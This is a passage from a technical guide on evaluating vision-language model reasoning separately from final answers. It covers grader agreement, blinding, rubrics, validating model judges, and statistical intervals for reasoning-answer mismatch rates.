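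To estimate agreement between graders in the GPT-4V study, Jin and colleagues recruited additional internal medicine physicians to grade the 34 internal medicine questions. The kappa was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for step-by-step reasoning. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The main results did not use these extra grades.

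Agreement was lowest for image comprehension, the component with by far the most reported flaws. A different physician could have flagged different image descriptions, and perhaps a different number of them. The other 173 questions had only one grader each, so agreement is unknown for dermatology, ophthalmology and the other specialties. The kappas are also imprecise. *Seeing is not Enough* had a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.84 with 120 examples, and 34 examples would usually give a much wider one, so some of the difference between 0.470 and 0.698 could be due to chance.

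*BrainTRACE* (2026) studied VLMs that reason about brain MRI scans. Two reviewers rated the quality of 60 responses, covering six kinds of reasoning step, on a five-point scale. Their agreement was as high as 0.94 for one kind of step but only 0.31 for the final synthesis, in which the model had to combine the evidence. Each figure is based on few examples. The paper attributes the low agreement on the synthesis to its greater ambiguity and the amount of evidence involved.

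Jin's physicians, by contrast, agreed most about the section containing the overall argument. This may be because the rubric linked incorrect reasoning to an incorrect conclusion and the physicians knew the official answer. Two graders could then agree by checking the conclusion, even if they would have disagreed about the argument. The study has no data to confirm this.

Graders agree more easily about answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators judged only whether a model's answer was correct, and pairs of them agreed 98.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle varying numbers of graders, was 0.86. The difference between the two figures suggests that nearly all the judgements had the same label, so chance agreement would have been about 88%.

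| Study | What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Three sections of each response, on a three-grade scale | 0.470, 0.562 and 0.698 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether each sentence was correct | 0.72 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Lin and colleagues | Whether each passage used the image or the text, and whether it was correct | 0.85 (Cohen's kappa) |
| *BrainTRACE* | Quality of six kinds of step, on a five-point scale | 0.31 to 0.94 (weighted kappa) |
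| *RECAP* | Which of three explanations best matched the image, and which was most coherent | 0.55 and 0.48 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* | Whether the final answer was correct | 0.86 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for similar ratings, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders. The studies used different measures and tasks, so the table can't rank them by quality. Wu's 0.72 doesn't show that the students graded better than the physicians, because the students had simpler material and only two labels to choose from.

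### Settling disagreements

Agreement figures should come from the graders' first, independent grades, because agreement after discussion doesn't show whether the rubric works without it. Lin and colleagues calculated kappa before a senior referee settled the disputed labels. Most of those disputes concerned passages where the model moved from describing the image to reasoning about it, which suggests that the rubric needed to distinguish the two more clearly.

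Having a referee settle disagreements is quick and keeps the original grades independent, but the final label then depends on one person. Wu's annotators instead met after every 100 examples to discuss disagreements and refine their annotations. These meetings can expose an ambiguous definition before it affects the whole dataset, though a confident grader may persuade the others to accept a wrong grade. If the graders change the rubric, they need to recheck the examples they graded under the old one.

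Zeng and colleagues had two annotators label each solution, and a supervisor reviewed any conflict over whether the solution was correct or where its first error occurred. The researchers then sent half of the labelled questions through a second round of checks and inspected about 10% themselves. The VisualProcessBench researchers divided their data into ten batches and returned any batch with faulty annotations for relabelling.

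The rule for settling disagreements between graders can change the result as much as the rubric does. The trace error that Uesato and colleagues reported depended heavily on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake. Even experts can disagree for good reasons, as they did over explanations in IQBench, a set of visual IQ puzzles. Keeping every original grade lets readers see how much the final figure depends on how disagreements were settled.

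### How knowing the answer can affect the grade

A grader who knows that an answer is wrong may keep looking until some step seems to be at fault, while one who knows that it is right may read quickly and fill gaps charitably. Both habits move the reasoning grade towards the answer grade. The study then finds fewer of the mismatches that separate grading is meant to measure, where right reasoning comes with a wrong answer or wrong reasoning with a right one.

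*MR-GSM8K* automatically counts a solution as incorrect if its final answer differs from the reference. Annotators judge the correctness of the whole solution only if its answer is right. Under this rule, the bar-chart response that correctly computes 8 but picks (C) 10 would count as incorrect, and no response could go in the cell for right reasoning with a wrong answer.

The rule suits Zeng and colleagues' purpose of testing whether models could find errors in other models' solutions. A maths solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, even if only in its last line. The overall label doesn't show where the error is, but annotators also recorded the first wrong step of every incorrect solution. A researcher could use those step labels to find solutions that went wrong only at the end, and so recover some cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer.

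Lin and colleagues tried to have the reasoning graded separately from the final answer. They sampled 200 wrong-answer responses from a small VLM and gave two annotators the image, question, response and reference answer. They told the annotators to judge each passage by its logic and its match with the image, without adjusting the labels to fit the final answer. The annotators labelled 5,157 of the 6,875 relevant tokens, or 75%, as part of correct passages. An automatic "incorrect" label for each response wouldn't show that most of this text was sound. But an explanation can still be wrong overall when most of its passages are correct, and the final answer may still have influenced the annotators despite the instructions. The sample had no responses with right answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether similar steps received better grades when the answer was correct.

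A study can also hide the answer from its graders, which is called blinding. In *RECAP*, ten annotators ranked three unlabelled explanations of the same image from models trained in different ways. The grading page hid the reference answer, and annotators could not reveal it after opening an example. They ranked the explanations separately on how well they matched the image and on coherence. Explanations from the paper's own method won 62.1% of comparisons on matching the image but only 40.5% on coherence, so the two rankings did not just repeat one overall impression. The annotators agreed only moderately on both criteria.

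Blinding makes the reasoning grade more independent of the answer grade, but it removes information that graders need. Jin's physicians got 46 of the 207 questions wrong when working from memory, and ten wrong even with outside resources. Without the official explanation, they might have marked sound reasoning as flawed on some of these questions because it contradicted their own mistaken diagnosis. The official explanation probably helped them find real flaws, but knowing the correct answer may have made them more lenient towards responses that reached it. The net effect on the 35.5% figure is unknown because the physicians did not grade the same responses both with and without the answer.

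Hiding the reference answer also doesn't hide the model's choice. Many explanations name it in their last sentence, which researchers have to remove before grading, and some mention it throughout. A competent grader can often work out the correct answer anyway, as with the bar chart. Concealing whether the model answered correctly is more useful. This would have been easy for GPT-4V's image descriptions, which had their own section, but harder for its step-by-step reasoning, which shared a section with the final answer.

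Grading in two passes keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. Graders first judge the reasoning without seeing the reference answer or the model's choice, and the researchers save those grades. The graders then receive the official explanation and can revise a grade if they give a reason. The number and direction of the revisions show how much the extra information mattered. Graders have to read every response twice, which may be too expensive when they are specialists.

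### A short rubric and an order of work

The following rubric grades three components. It treats an error as major if later reasoning depends on it, even when the final answer is right.

| Component | Correct | Minor fault | Major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | All relevant claims about the image are true | A false or missing detail that no later step depends on | A false or missing detail that a later step depends on |
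| Background knowledge | The facts and formulas are true and suit the question | An imprecise statement that no later step depends on | A false statement or unsuitable formula that a later step depends on |
| Inference | Each step follows from the earlier ones | A gap that a competent reader could easily fill | A step that does not follow, or a gap that the reader could not fill |

Graders judge an inference by whether it follows from the claims it starts from, so a single misreading doesn't count twice. The response that read the bars as 12 and 22 and computed 10 has a major fault in reading the image but a correct inference. The response that read them as 10 and 18 also has a major image-reading fault, although its two errors cancel. Graders skip remarks that can't be checked and can mark a component "unable to judge". The reasoning as a whole counts as right if it has no major fault. A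 second, stricter count also treats reasoning with minor faults as wrong.

1. Before seeing any results, write the rubric, the rule for combining component grades and the rule for settling disputes.
2. Choose graders who can answer the questions themselves or follow an expert explanation. Train them on practice examples that will not count towards the results.
3. Remove the model's name and final answer from each response, and shuffle the responses.
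4. Have two graders work independently on every response. If that costs too much, give both graders a random sample from every subject area.
5. Save these first grades, then provide the reference explanation and record any revisions with the reasons for them.
6. Reveal the model's final answer and record separately whether it is correct and whether the reasoning leads to it.
7. Calculate raw agreement and kappa for each component from the first grades.
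8. Send disagreements to a third grader, and publish the original grades beside the final ones.

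## Using another model to grade the reasoning

Grading by hand is practical for a few hundred responses, but many studies produce thousands. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's reasoning or answers. *IQBench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to grade about 3,150 explanations, while three human experts graded 100. Some responses are also too long for people to read in large numbers. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles, in which the median attempt contained about 11,600 tokens of reasoning and the longest about 202,000.

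A judge model is inexpensive to run and applies the same prompt to every response, but it can also repeat the same mistake. For example, a judge that can't distinguish possible folds from impossible ones could misjudge nearly every explanation of a folding puzzle, whereas a tired person might misjudge a few explanations of any kind.

### Three jobs for a judge

| Job | What the judge needs | How it can go wrong |
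|---|---|---|
| Compare the reasoning with a reference solution | The question, the reference solution and the reasoning | It misses false details that the reference does not mention, or rejects a sound solution that takes a different route |
| Check whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer | The question, any options and the full response | It misreads the conclusion of the reasoning, or overlooks a late change of answer |
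| Find the first faulty step | The question, the image and the reasoning | It misses a subtle error, or blames a correct step |

The bar-chart response misreads the bars as 12 and 22, computes a difference of 10 and picks (C) 10. A judge with a reference solution can see that bar B should be 20, so it should fail the reasoning. A judge that checks only whether the reasoning leads to the answer should pass it, because a difference of 10 leads to (C). A judge looking for the first faulty step should name the misreading of bar B, but it needs the chart to find that error.

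### A judge that could not see the puzzles

*IQBench* has 500 visual puzzles, 50 for each of ten kinds of test. Most are open questions, and 110 are multiple-choice. Pham and colleagues supplied the correct answers and wrote reference solutions averaging 48 words, though some puzzles have no reference solution. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded. They ran one of these, OpenAI's o3, on only three of the ten tests.

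The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the question, the reference solution, the correct answer, and the tested model's reasoning and answer, but not the image. It scored the reasoning 1 if the reasoning was correct and matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. The prompt also instructed the judge to consider whether the reasoning "leads to the correct final answer". The judge could therefore fail sound reasoning just because the tested model picked the wrong option.

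To check the judge, the researchers randomly selected 100 responses by OpenAI's o4-mini, and three experts graded the reasoning independently. The judge's average score for o4-mini was 0.696 and the experts' was 0.68. The paper concludes that the judge is a reliable substitute for human graders, but the judge's and the experts' scores differ greatly on individual tests.

| Test | o4-mini's answer accuracy | Judge's reasoning score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
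|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical reasoning | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Deduction with figures | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3D spatial reasoning | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Syllogisms | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Inductive verbal reasoning | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Figure series | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
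| Number series | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter anagrams | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Other anagrams | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The judge and the experts disagreed most on the 3D puzzles, where the judge approved 82% of o4-mini's explanations and the experts approved 20% to 30%. This is likely because the judge couldn't see the puzzle images. A statement about which face of a folded cube ends up on top can sound convincing whether or not it is true, and a short reference solution may not mention that face. But the researchers didn't repeat the grading with a judge that could see the puzzles, so they couldn't confirm this.

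This disagreement would greatly change the four-cell table. The judge approved the reasoning in 41 of the 50 3D responses, but only 17 of the 50 had correct answers, so at least 24 would count as right reasoning with a wrong answer. The experts' low scores on the 3D puzzles suggest that most of those 24 had faulty reasoning, though the paper includes two examples of right reasoning with a wrong answer from other kinds of puzzle.

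The experts disagreed on the five-letter anagrams. Expert 1 approved 90% of the explanations, Expert 2 approved none and Expert 3 approved 10%, so their average of 0.33 does not reflect any one expert's judgement. Expert 1 may have given credit for a sensible way of rearranging the letters even when it produced the wrong word, but the paper does not explain the difference. Pham and colleagues also note that most of the judge's scores fall within the range of the experts' scores, but on this test any score from 0.00 to 0.90 would fall within that range.

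The overall averages are close because the differences between the judge and the experts on individual tests cancel out. The judge's score was 0.59 above the experts' average on the 3D puzzles but 0.23 below it on each anagram test. Across all ten tests, the judge averaged only 0.01 higher, although its score typically differed from the experts' by about 0.15 in either direction. The close match also depends heavily on Expert 1, since the other two experts averaged 0.61, well below the judge's 0.696.

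The judge and the experts also graded different sets of responses. The judge graded all 50 of o4-mini's responses on each test, while the experts graded about ten. With so few expert grades, chance could explain modest differences, such as the judge's 0.92 and the experts' average of 0.80 on mechanical reasoning. Chance is a poor explanation for the 3D result, because the judge failed only nine of the 50 explanations, while every expert failed at least seven of about ten. If those ten were drawn at random from the same 50, the probability that they would include at least seven the judge had failed is about 1 in 26,000.

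The judge and the experts both averaged 0.80 on inductive verbal reasoning, but they could have failed different responses. Measuring their agreement requires comparing their grades on the same responses, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The judge, which was made by OpenAI, may also have favoured OpenAI's models. On the 3D puzzles, it gave GPT-4o a reasoning score of 0.56, although only 20% of that model's answers were correct. For the four Google and Anthropic models, the reasoning score was within 0.06 of answer accuracy. On the figure series, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored at least 0.30 higher on reasoning than on answers, while the other four models scored lower on reasoning. But the experts also approved most of o4-mini's figure-series explanations, so at least some of that difference could be sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. The experts graded no other model's explanations,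 so the study can't separate the two possibilities.

It is also unclear what text the judge and the experts graded for o4-mini. The paper's prompt for reasoning models asks only for a final answer, so the judge and the experts may have graded a summary that left out some of the model's errors.

### Checking only whether the answer follows

A judge model's task is easier if it only has to decide whether a response contradicts itself. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper on training VLMs to reason more soundly, used such a judge to evaluate its models. The judge identified the conclusion of the reasoning and recorded whether it agreed with the final answer. It didn't need the image or the correct answer.

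In one response, a model measuring a line with a ruler wrote that the line was approximately 5 cm long but gave 4 as its final answer, and the judge flagged the contradiction. In another, a model solved an equation and got 11, noted that 11 was not among the options, and declared without justification that the solution was 12. The judge flagged this response too. A judge that compared only the last sentence of the reasoning with the final answer would have missed the second problem, because both gave 12.

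The prompt also had rules for less obvious cases. The judge accepted reasonable rounding and missing units, and compared an option letter with the text of that option. It counted a response with no final answer as consistent. That rule avoids wrongly marking a response as contradictory, but it also passes some incomplete responses.

To test the judge, Jia and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand, randomly choosing 20 from each of five benchmarks. The judge flagged over 85% of the real contradictions (recall), and over 90% of the responses it flagged were contradictory (precision). This is better evidence than similar averages would be, because the judge and the human checkers assessed the same responses.

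These figures are still imprecise. The paper does not report how many of the 100 responses contained contradictions. If there were 20, missing three would give a measured recall of 85%, but the true recall could plausibly be from about 60% to 97%. Twenty would also be too few to show whether the judge worked equally well on every benchmark.

Precision also depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contradict themselves, and a judge has 85% recall and 90% precision. It finds 85 contradictions and wrongly flags about nine consistent responses, so its total of 94 is close to the true number. If only 20 of the 1,000 were contradictory and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would find 17 and wrongly flag about ten. Its precision would fall to roughly 62%, and it would report 27 contradictions instead of 20. A judge that worked well on one model can therefore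 overstate how often another model contradicts itself when that model rarely does.

The same paper also used GPT-4o to rate the general quality of reasoning from 0 to 1. The prompt covered calculation errors, unexplained changes of approach and logical gaps. The paper warns that single overall scores from a judge are prone to bias and hard to compare between responses. It does not report checking these ratings by hand, so its recall and precision figures support only the narrower test for contradictions.

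### Giving the judge more evidence

In *TuringSpace*, models solve spatial puzzles by clicking and dragging objects on a web page. Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models. They chose open-weight models because they could record these models' full reasoning.

Before writing the judge's prompt, the researchers read a sample of the reasoning to learn how the models failed. They then divided each attempt into numbered passages of up to about 500 characters. The judge received these passages, the model's actions, the cause of the failure and the correct solution. It had to identify the wrong belief that decided the outcome, give the passage where that belief first appeared, and record whether the model later corrected it. The numbering let people check each label against specific text.

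One author checked the labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of them. This is encouraging, but seeing a plausible label first can influence the checker's decision. The 92% also covers several kinds of label, so it does not show how reliable each kind was. One kind recorded whether the model had described something that the screenshot did not show, but the paper does not list screenshots among this judge's inputs.

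A second check in the same paper provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned one of ten causes to each of 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 itself. This time the judge had the screenshots, an image of the solved puzzle and the puzzle's program, which it could run to replay the attempt. An author then independently labelled the same failures. The two sets of labels matched in 90.3% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.88). The researchers used the human labels for their final results.

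Both checks covered only failed attempts, so the judge had to identify what had gone wrong without first deciding whether anything had. Finding faulty reasoning behind correct answers would require a judge that can also recognise when nothing is wrong, and these results don't measure that.

### How well models find planted errors

Researchers can also test judges on reasoning with a known error. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) contains 1,027 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service exams. OpenAI's o3 rewrote each published solution as short steps, then inserted an error at a randomly chosen step and rewrote the later steps to fit. There were 24 types of error, including miscounting, confusing two directions and drawing the wrong conclusion from correct steps. Annotators working independently agreed with the benchmark on the first faulty step in 438 of 473 cases (92.6%).

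The researchers gave 23 models the image, the question and the faulty solution, and asked them to find the first incorrect step. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 60.9%, and Idefics2-8B, a small open model, had the lowest, 17.5%. Google's open Gemma 3-27B scored 60.5%, too close to Claude for the test to separate them. OpenAI's o3, which had written the errors, found only 52.1% of them.

Models were better at checking a single claim than at following a whole argument. On average, they found 57.8% of unjustified generalisations but only 28.7% of errors in the order of the steps. When only the final deduction was wrong, they identified the error 37.6% of the time, and they often marked an earlier, correct step as the error instead. For example, one solution sorted six figures correctly by symmetry but matched the result to the wrong option. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, marked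 the sorting step as the error.

Like human graders, a judge with this tendency could reject sound reasoning because the answer is wrong. The study would then undercount cases where sound reasoning accompanies a wrong answer.

*MMErroR* tests whether models can identify which of four types of error a piece of reasoning contains: misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, using incorrect background knowledge or reasoning badly. GPT-5 inserted one error into each of 1,997 pieces of reasoning about science, mathematics, charts and other subjects. Twenty experts helped check an initial set of 10,000 examples, and the researchers discarded any example whose error was ambiguous.

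Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 12 models when told that the reasoning contained an error, naming the correct error type 66.65% of the time. Human experts scored between about 76% and 90%, and random guessing scored 23%. In a harder version, the models first had to decide whether there was an error. Gemini's score fell to 61.39%, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell from 39.46% to 18.13%. Some models that can often classify an error when told it exists evidently fail to notice it when they aren't told.

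Both tests gave the models only faulty reasoning, so neither measured how often a model would reject sound reasoning or penalised it for doing so. The *PRISM-Bench* dataset also includes the correct solutions, which researchers could use to measure this. The scores also don't directly measure accuracy on the four-cell table, because a judge that blames the wrong step has still recognised that the reasoning is faulty, which may be enough to put the response in the correct cell. Both papers tested models that their developers have since replaced, and newer models may do better.

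A model that solves puzzles well may still be a poor judge of reasoning. Across the 23 models tested on *PRISM-Bench*, the rank correlation between solving puzzles and finding errors was 0.32. Gemma 3-27B ranked second at finding errors but solved only 21.0% of the puzzles. Even when o3 solved a puzzle correctly, it missed the error planted in the reasoning for that puzzle 44.3% of the time.

A given model may still judge better on questions it can solve. In *MMErroR*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 85.5% of a sample of questions for which it had identified the error type, compared with 74.5% of those for which it had not. This may be because some questions are easier both to solve and to judge. The difference is also too small for solving ability to replace direct testing of the judge.

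The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's performance. Qian and colleagues compared prompts that asked the judge for the faulty step immediately with prompts that asked for an explanation first. Asking for the explanation first lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 20.7 percentage points and raised that of Kimi-VL, another small open model, by 21.4. Checking a judge's grades by hand with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge will perform with another.

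### Validating a judge

Researchers need to test a judge on the task, prompt and kind of response they plan to use it for. They can start by having the judge grade all the responses, then sort the responses into the four-cell table. People then grade a sample from every cell without seeing the judge's grades. A single random sample of all the responses is less useful because it may include very few from the rarer cells.

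Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses as follows:

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge approves the reasoning** | 540 | 80 |
| **Judge rejects the reasoning** | 60 | 320 |

A random sample of 100 would include only about six responses from the cell with 60, so the researchers instead have people grade 50 from each cell. The graders find wrong reasoning in 40 of the 50 responses (80%) from the cell with 60, and in four of the 50 (8%) from the cell with 540. The estimated number of correct answers with wrong reasoning is 0.80 × 60 + 0.08 × 540, or about 91, compared with the judge's count of 60. Checking only the responses that the judge had rejected would have lowered the estimate to 48, because it would have missed the judge's errors in the largest cell.

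Researchers should have at least two people grade each sampled response, to compare how closely the judge agrees with people with how closely people agree with each other. They should report both levels of agreement for each kind of task, along with the number of responses. On *IQBench*'s anagrams, for instance, the experts would first have needed to agree on what counted as sound reasoning. If the judge grades several models, each model also needs its own sample, since the judge may favour some models' writing.

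Researchers can test whether the final answer influences the judge by removing it from the response and having the judge grade the reasoning again. They can also attach a correct answer to one copy of the reasoning and a wrong answer to another. If the grade for the reasoning changes, the judge is not grading the reasoning independently of the answer. The grade should change if the judge is checking consistency, because it is then comparing the reasoning with the answer.

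A judge needs the image whenever it grades claims about the image, unless the reference describes every relevant detail. Even with the image, it can still misread it, as the *PRISM-Bench* scores show. Researchers can test for this by changing one visual detail in a sound explanation, such as the stated height of a bar, and checking whether the judge rejects the altered version and still accepts the original. If it accepts both, people will have to grade the image-reading steps.

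## Combining the two grades and calculating the gap

Once each response has a grade for its reasoning and another for its final answer, researchers can fill in the four-cell table by counting the responses that belong in each cell. The letters below stand for these counts.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | a | b |
| **Reasoning wrong** | c | d |

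Accuracy is (a + c) divided by the total. The share of responses with right reasoning is (a + b) divided by the total. The mismatches are b, where the reasoning is right but the answer is wrong, and c, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. The same count of mismatches can give very different percentages depending on what it is divided by.

### Shares of all responses and shares of right answers

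In the medical study, Jin and colleagues reported flawed reasoning behind 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers. This figure is c ÷ (a + c), or about 60 of 169 right answers. The same 60 responses are 29% of all 207 responses, which is c ÷ (a + b + c + d).

Measuring this mismatch as a share of right answers is more useful to someone who knows an answer is right and wants to know whether the explanation is safe to learn from. Measuring it as a share of all responses shows how often a user will encounter it overall. That share can be low simply because the model gets few answers right, so it is a poor way to compare the reasoning of strong and weak models.

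*MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models recognise people's stances in social media interactions, reports 192 correct labels with weak reasoning, or 2.00% of all predictions. Converting this to a share of right answers requires the accuracy. It would be 4% if half of the predictions were right and 8% if a quarter were. The 14.9% reported for MathVista is also a share of all responses, so it can't be compared directly with Jin's 35.5%.

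There are also two rates for responses with right reasoning and a wrong answer. Dividing b, the number of these responses, by the total gives their share of all responses. Dividing b by a + b gives the share of responses with right reasoning that have a wrong answer.

### How precise the rate is

A different set of 207 medical questions would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation could be. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

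The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which assumes that the results of repeated studies would follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations with known accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a small sample has no errors. If graders found no flawed reasoning behind 20 right answers, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 20 examples can't prove that the model never makes such errors.

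Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For an observed share p among n responses, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 0% to 16% for 0 of 20, and about 29% to 43% for Jin's 60 of 169. The n is 169 because the rate is a share of right answers, and using all 207 responses would make the interval too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate, based on simulations of evaluations with 15 to 100 examples.

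The interval doesn't allow for grading errors. Stricter physicians than Jin's could have produced a rate outside it from the same responses.

Grading errors matter even more when a model judge supplies the grades. In the invented example where a judge graded 1,000 responses, it found wrong reasoning behind 60 of 600 right answers, or 10%, with a Wilson interval of 8% to 13%. Human checks raised the estimate to about 91, or 15%, which is outside that interval.

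Although the judge graded 1,000 responses, the precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on the 50 that human graders checked in the largest cell, which has 540 responses. They found wrong reasoning in four of the 50. The Wilson interval for that proportion is 3% to 19%, or 17 to 102 of the 540 responses. Adding the estimated 48 from the other cell gives a total of 65 to 150 responses with wrong reasoning, or 11% to 25% of right answers.

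High agreement between a judge and people doesn't remove this problem. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores often showed differences that did not exist. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. For grades of right or wrong, a higher Cohen's kappa lowered the risk but did not eliminate it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human grades and uses that estimate to correct the rates, intervals and tests. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades. Using a judge this way is only worthwhile if its scores follow the human grades fairly closely.

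### How many right answers luck could explain

Some right answers with flawed reasoning are lucky guesses. To estimate how many, suppose that GPT-4V either knew the answer to a medical question or picked one of the five options blindly. A blind guess is wrong four times in five, so each lucky guess should come with four unlucky ones. GPT-4V gave 38 wrong answers, which implies about 38 ÷ 4, or 9.5, lucky guesses. In general:

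expected lucky guesses = wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

About 10 of the 207 answers would therefore be right by chance, far fewer than the 60 right answers with flawed reasoning.

The estimate assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but models can often rule out some options. If GPT-4V had always narrowed the choice to two options, one of them correct, its 38 wrong answers would imply about 38 lucky guesses, which is still fewer than 60. Some wrong answers probably came from confident mistakes rather than guesses, which would make the number of lucky guesses smaller.

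In the remaining responses, GPT-4V gave flawed reasoning but reached the answer by a method better than random guessing. It could have recognised the disease from one feature of an image while misdescribing another, or relied on the question's wording and its own medical knowledge. Some of the 60 responses may also have had only minor faults.

Luck can explain much more when there are only two options. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked four small VLMs whether an image would persuade viewers of a message such as "Make coffee at home". They published all four cells as percentages of about 206 test examples, averaged over five versions of the test. The table shows the results before they trained the models on the task.

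| Model | Valid reasoning, right answer | Invalid reasoning, right answer | Valid reasoning, wrong answer | Invalid reasoning, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.3% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 13.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.7% | 16.3% | 25.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.0% | 30.7% | 17.7% | 26.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.4% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 28.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong 38.8% of the time. Because the questions were yes-or-no and half the images were persuasive, blind guessing would produce as many right answers as wrong ones. Lucky guesses could therefore make up 38.8% of all its responses, more than enough to account for the 20.9% that had a right answer and invalid reasoning. These counts alone can't rule out guessing, but they don't show that the model guessed.

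The table also shows that valid reasoning was some evidence of a right answer for Phi-3.5-Vision, but not for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Phi-3.5-Vision gave valid reasoning for 71.1% of its right answers and 57.8% of its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.7% and 64.7%.

Lee and colleagues used models as judges, and random errors by a judge make two such rates look more alike. GPT-6 Astra judged whether the reasoning matched the image. In a check on 100 explanations, its accuracy averaged 79.2% across two groups, the explanations that people considered grounded in the image and those they did not.

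In this study, reasoning is "valid" only if its claims about the image are true and it supports the answer given. A model that misjudges what viewers find persuasive can meet both conditions and still be wrong. But a response that reads the bars as 12 and 20, computes 8 and picks (C) 10 would count as invalid, because its answer contradicts its reasoning. The column for valid reasoning with a wrong answer therefore excludes this kind of mismatch.

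### Why two averages cannot fill the table

Many studies report only accuracy and an average reasoning score. These give the table's column and row totals, but not its four cells. Suppose a model gets the answer right in 60% of responses and the reasoning right in 60%. These could be the same responses, with no mismatches. Or 40% of responses could have right reasoning with a wrong answer, another 40% wrong reasoning with a right answer, and only 20% both right.

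The averages do set limits. Let A be the accuracy and R the share of responses with right reasoning. The share with both right can't be larger than the smaller of R and A. It also can't be smaller than R + A − 1, because the four cells have to add up to 1. Subtracting these limits from R gives the possible range for right reasoning with a wrong answer:

max(0, R − A) ≤ share with right reasoning and a wrong answer ≤ min(R, 1 − A)

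Swapping R and A gives the range for wrong reasoning with a right answer. R − A equals the share of cases with right reasoning and a wrong answer minus the share with wrong reasoning and a right answer, so it is zero whenever the two shares are equal, even if both are large.

On IQBench, the set of visual IQ puzzles, the judge gave OpenAI's o4-mini an average reasoning score of 0.696. The model's ten accuracy scores average 0.586. Pham and colleagues report 0.615, but that must be an error, because 61.5% of 500 puzzles would be 307.5 right answers. With R = 0.696 and A = 0.586, the share of responses with right reasoning and a wrong answer is between 0.110 and 0.414, or 55 to 207 of the 500.

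The scores for individual tests narrow this range. o4-mini answered 94% of the number series correctly, so at most 6% of its responses there could combine right reasoning with a wrong answer. On the 3D puzzles, the judge approved far more explanations than there were right answers, so at least 48% of responses must have this mismatch. Averaging the limits for all ten tests gives a range of 12.4% to 25.4%, or 62 to 127 responses. The opposite mismatch, wrong reasoning with a right answer, accounts for 7 to 72 responses, or 2% to 25% of right answers.

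These limits would hold exactly if every grade were correct, but the judge's grades on the 3D puzzles were probably far too generous. Replacing the judge's 0.82 on that test with the human experts' average of 0.23 lowers the overall range to between 0.076 and 0.211. The new limits are rough because the experts graded so few responses.

Some researchers estimate how often right reasoning comes with a wrong answer by multiplying the averages. For o4-mini, this would give 0.696 × (1 − 0.586) = 0.288. The method assumes that the quality of the reasoning is unrelated to whether the answer is right, which is what a study of the two grades is supposed to find out. The result is also impossible here, because the limits from the individual tests cap it at 0.254.

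The limits apply in this form only if R is a share of responses. Barrios and Jin instead score how closely a model's steps match a set of reference steps. Their score, Match F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's steps that match the reference) with recall (the share of reference steps that the model covers). GPT-5 had an accuracy of 57.99% and an average Match F1 of 0.612. Every response could have scored close to 0.612, so the average does not mean that 61.2% of responses had correct reasoning.

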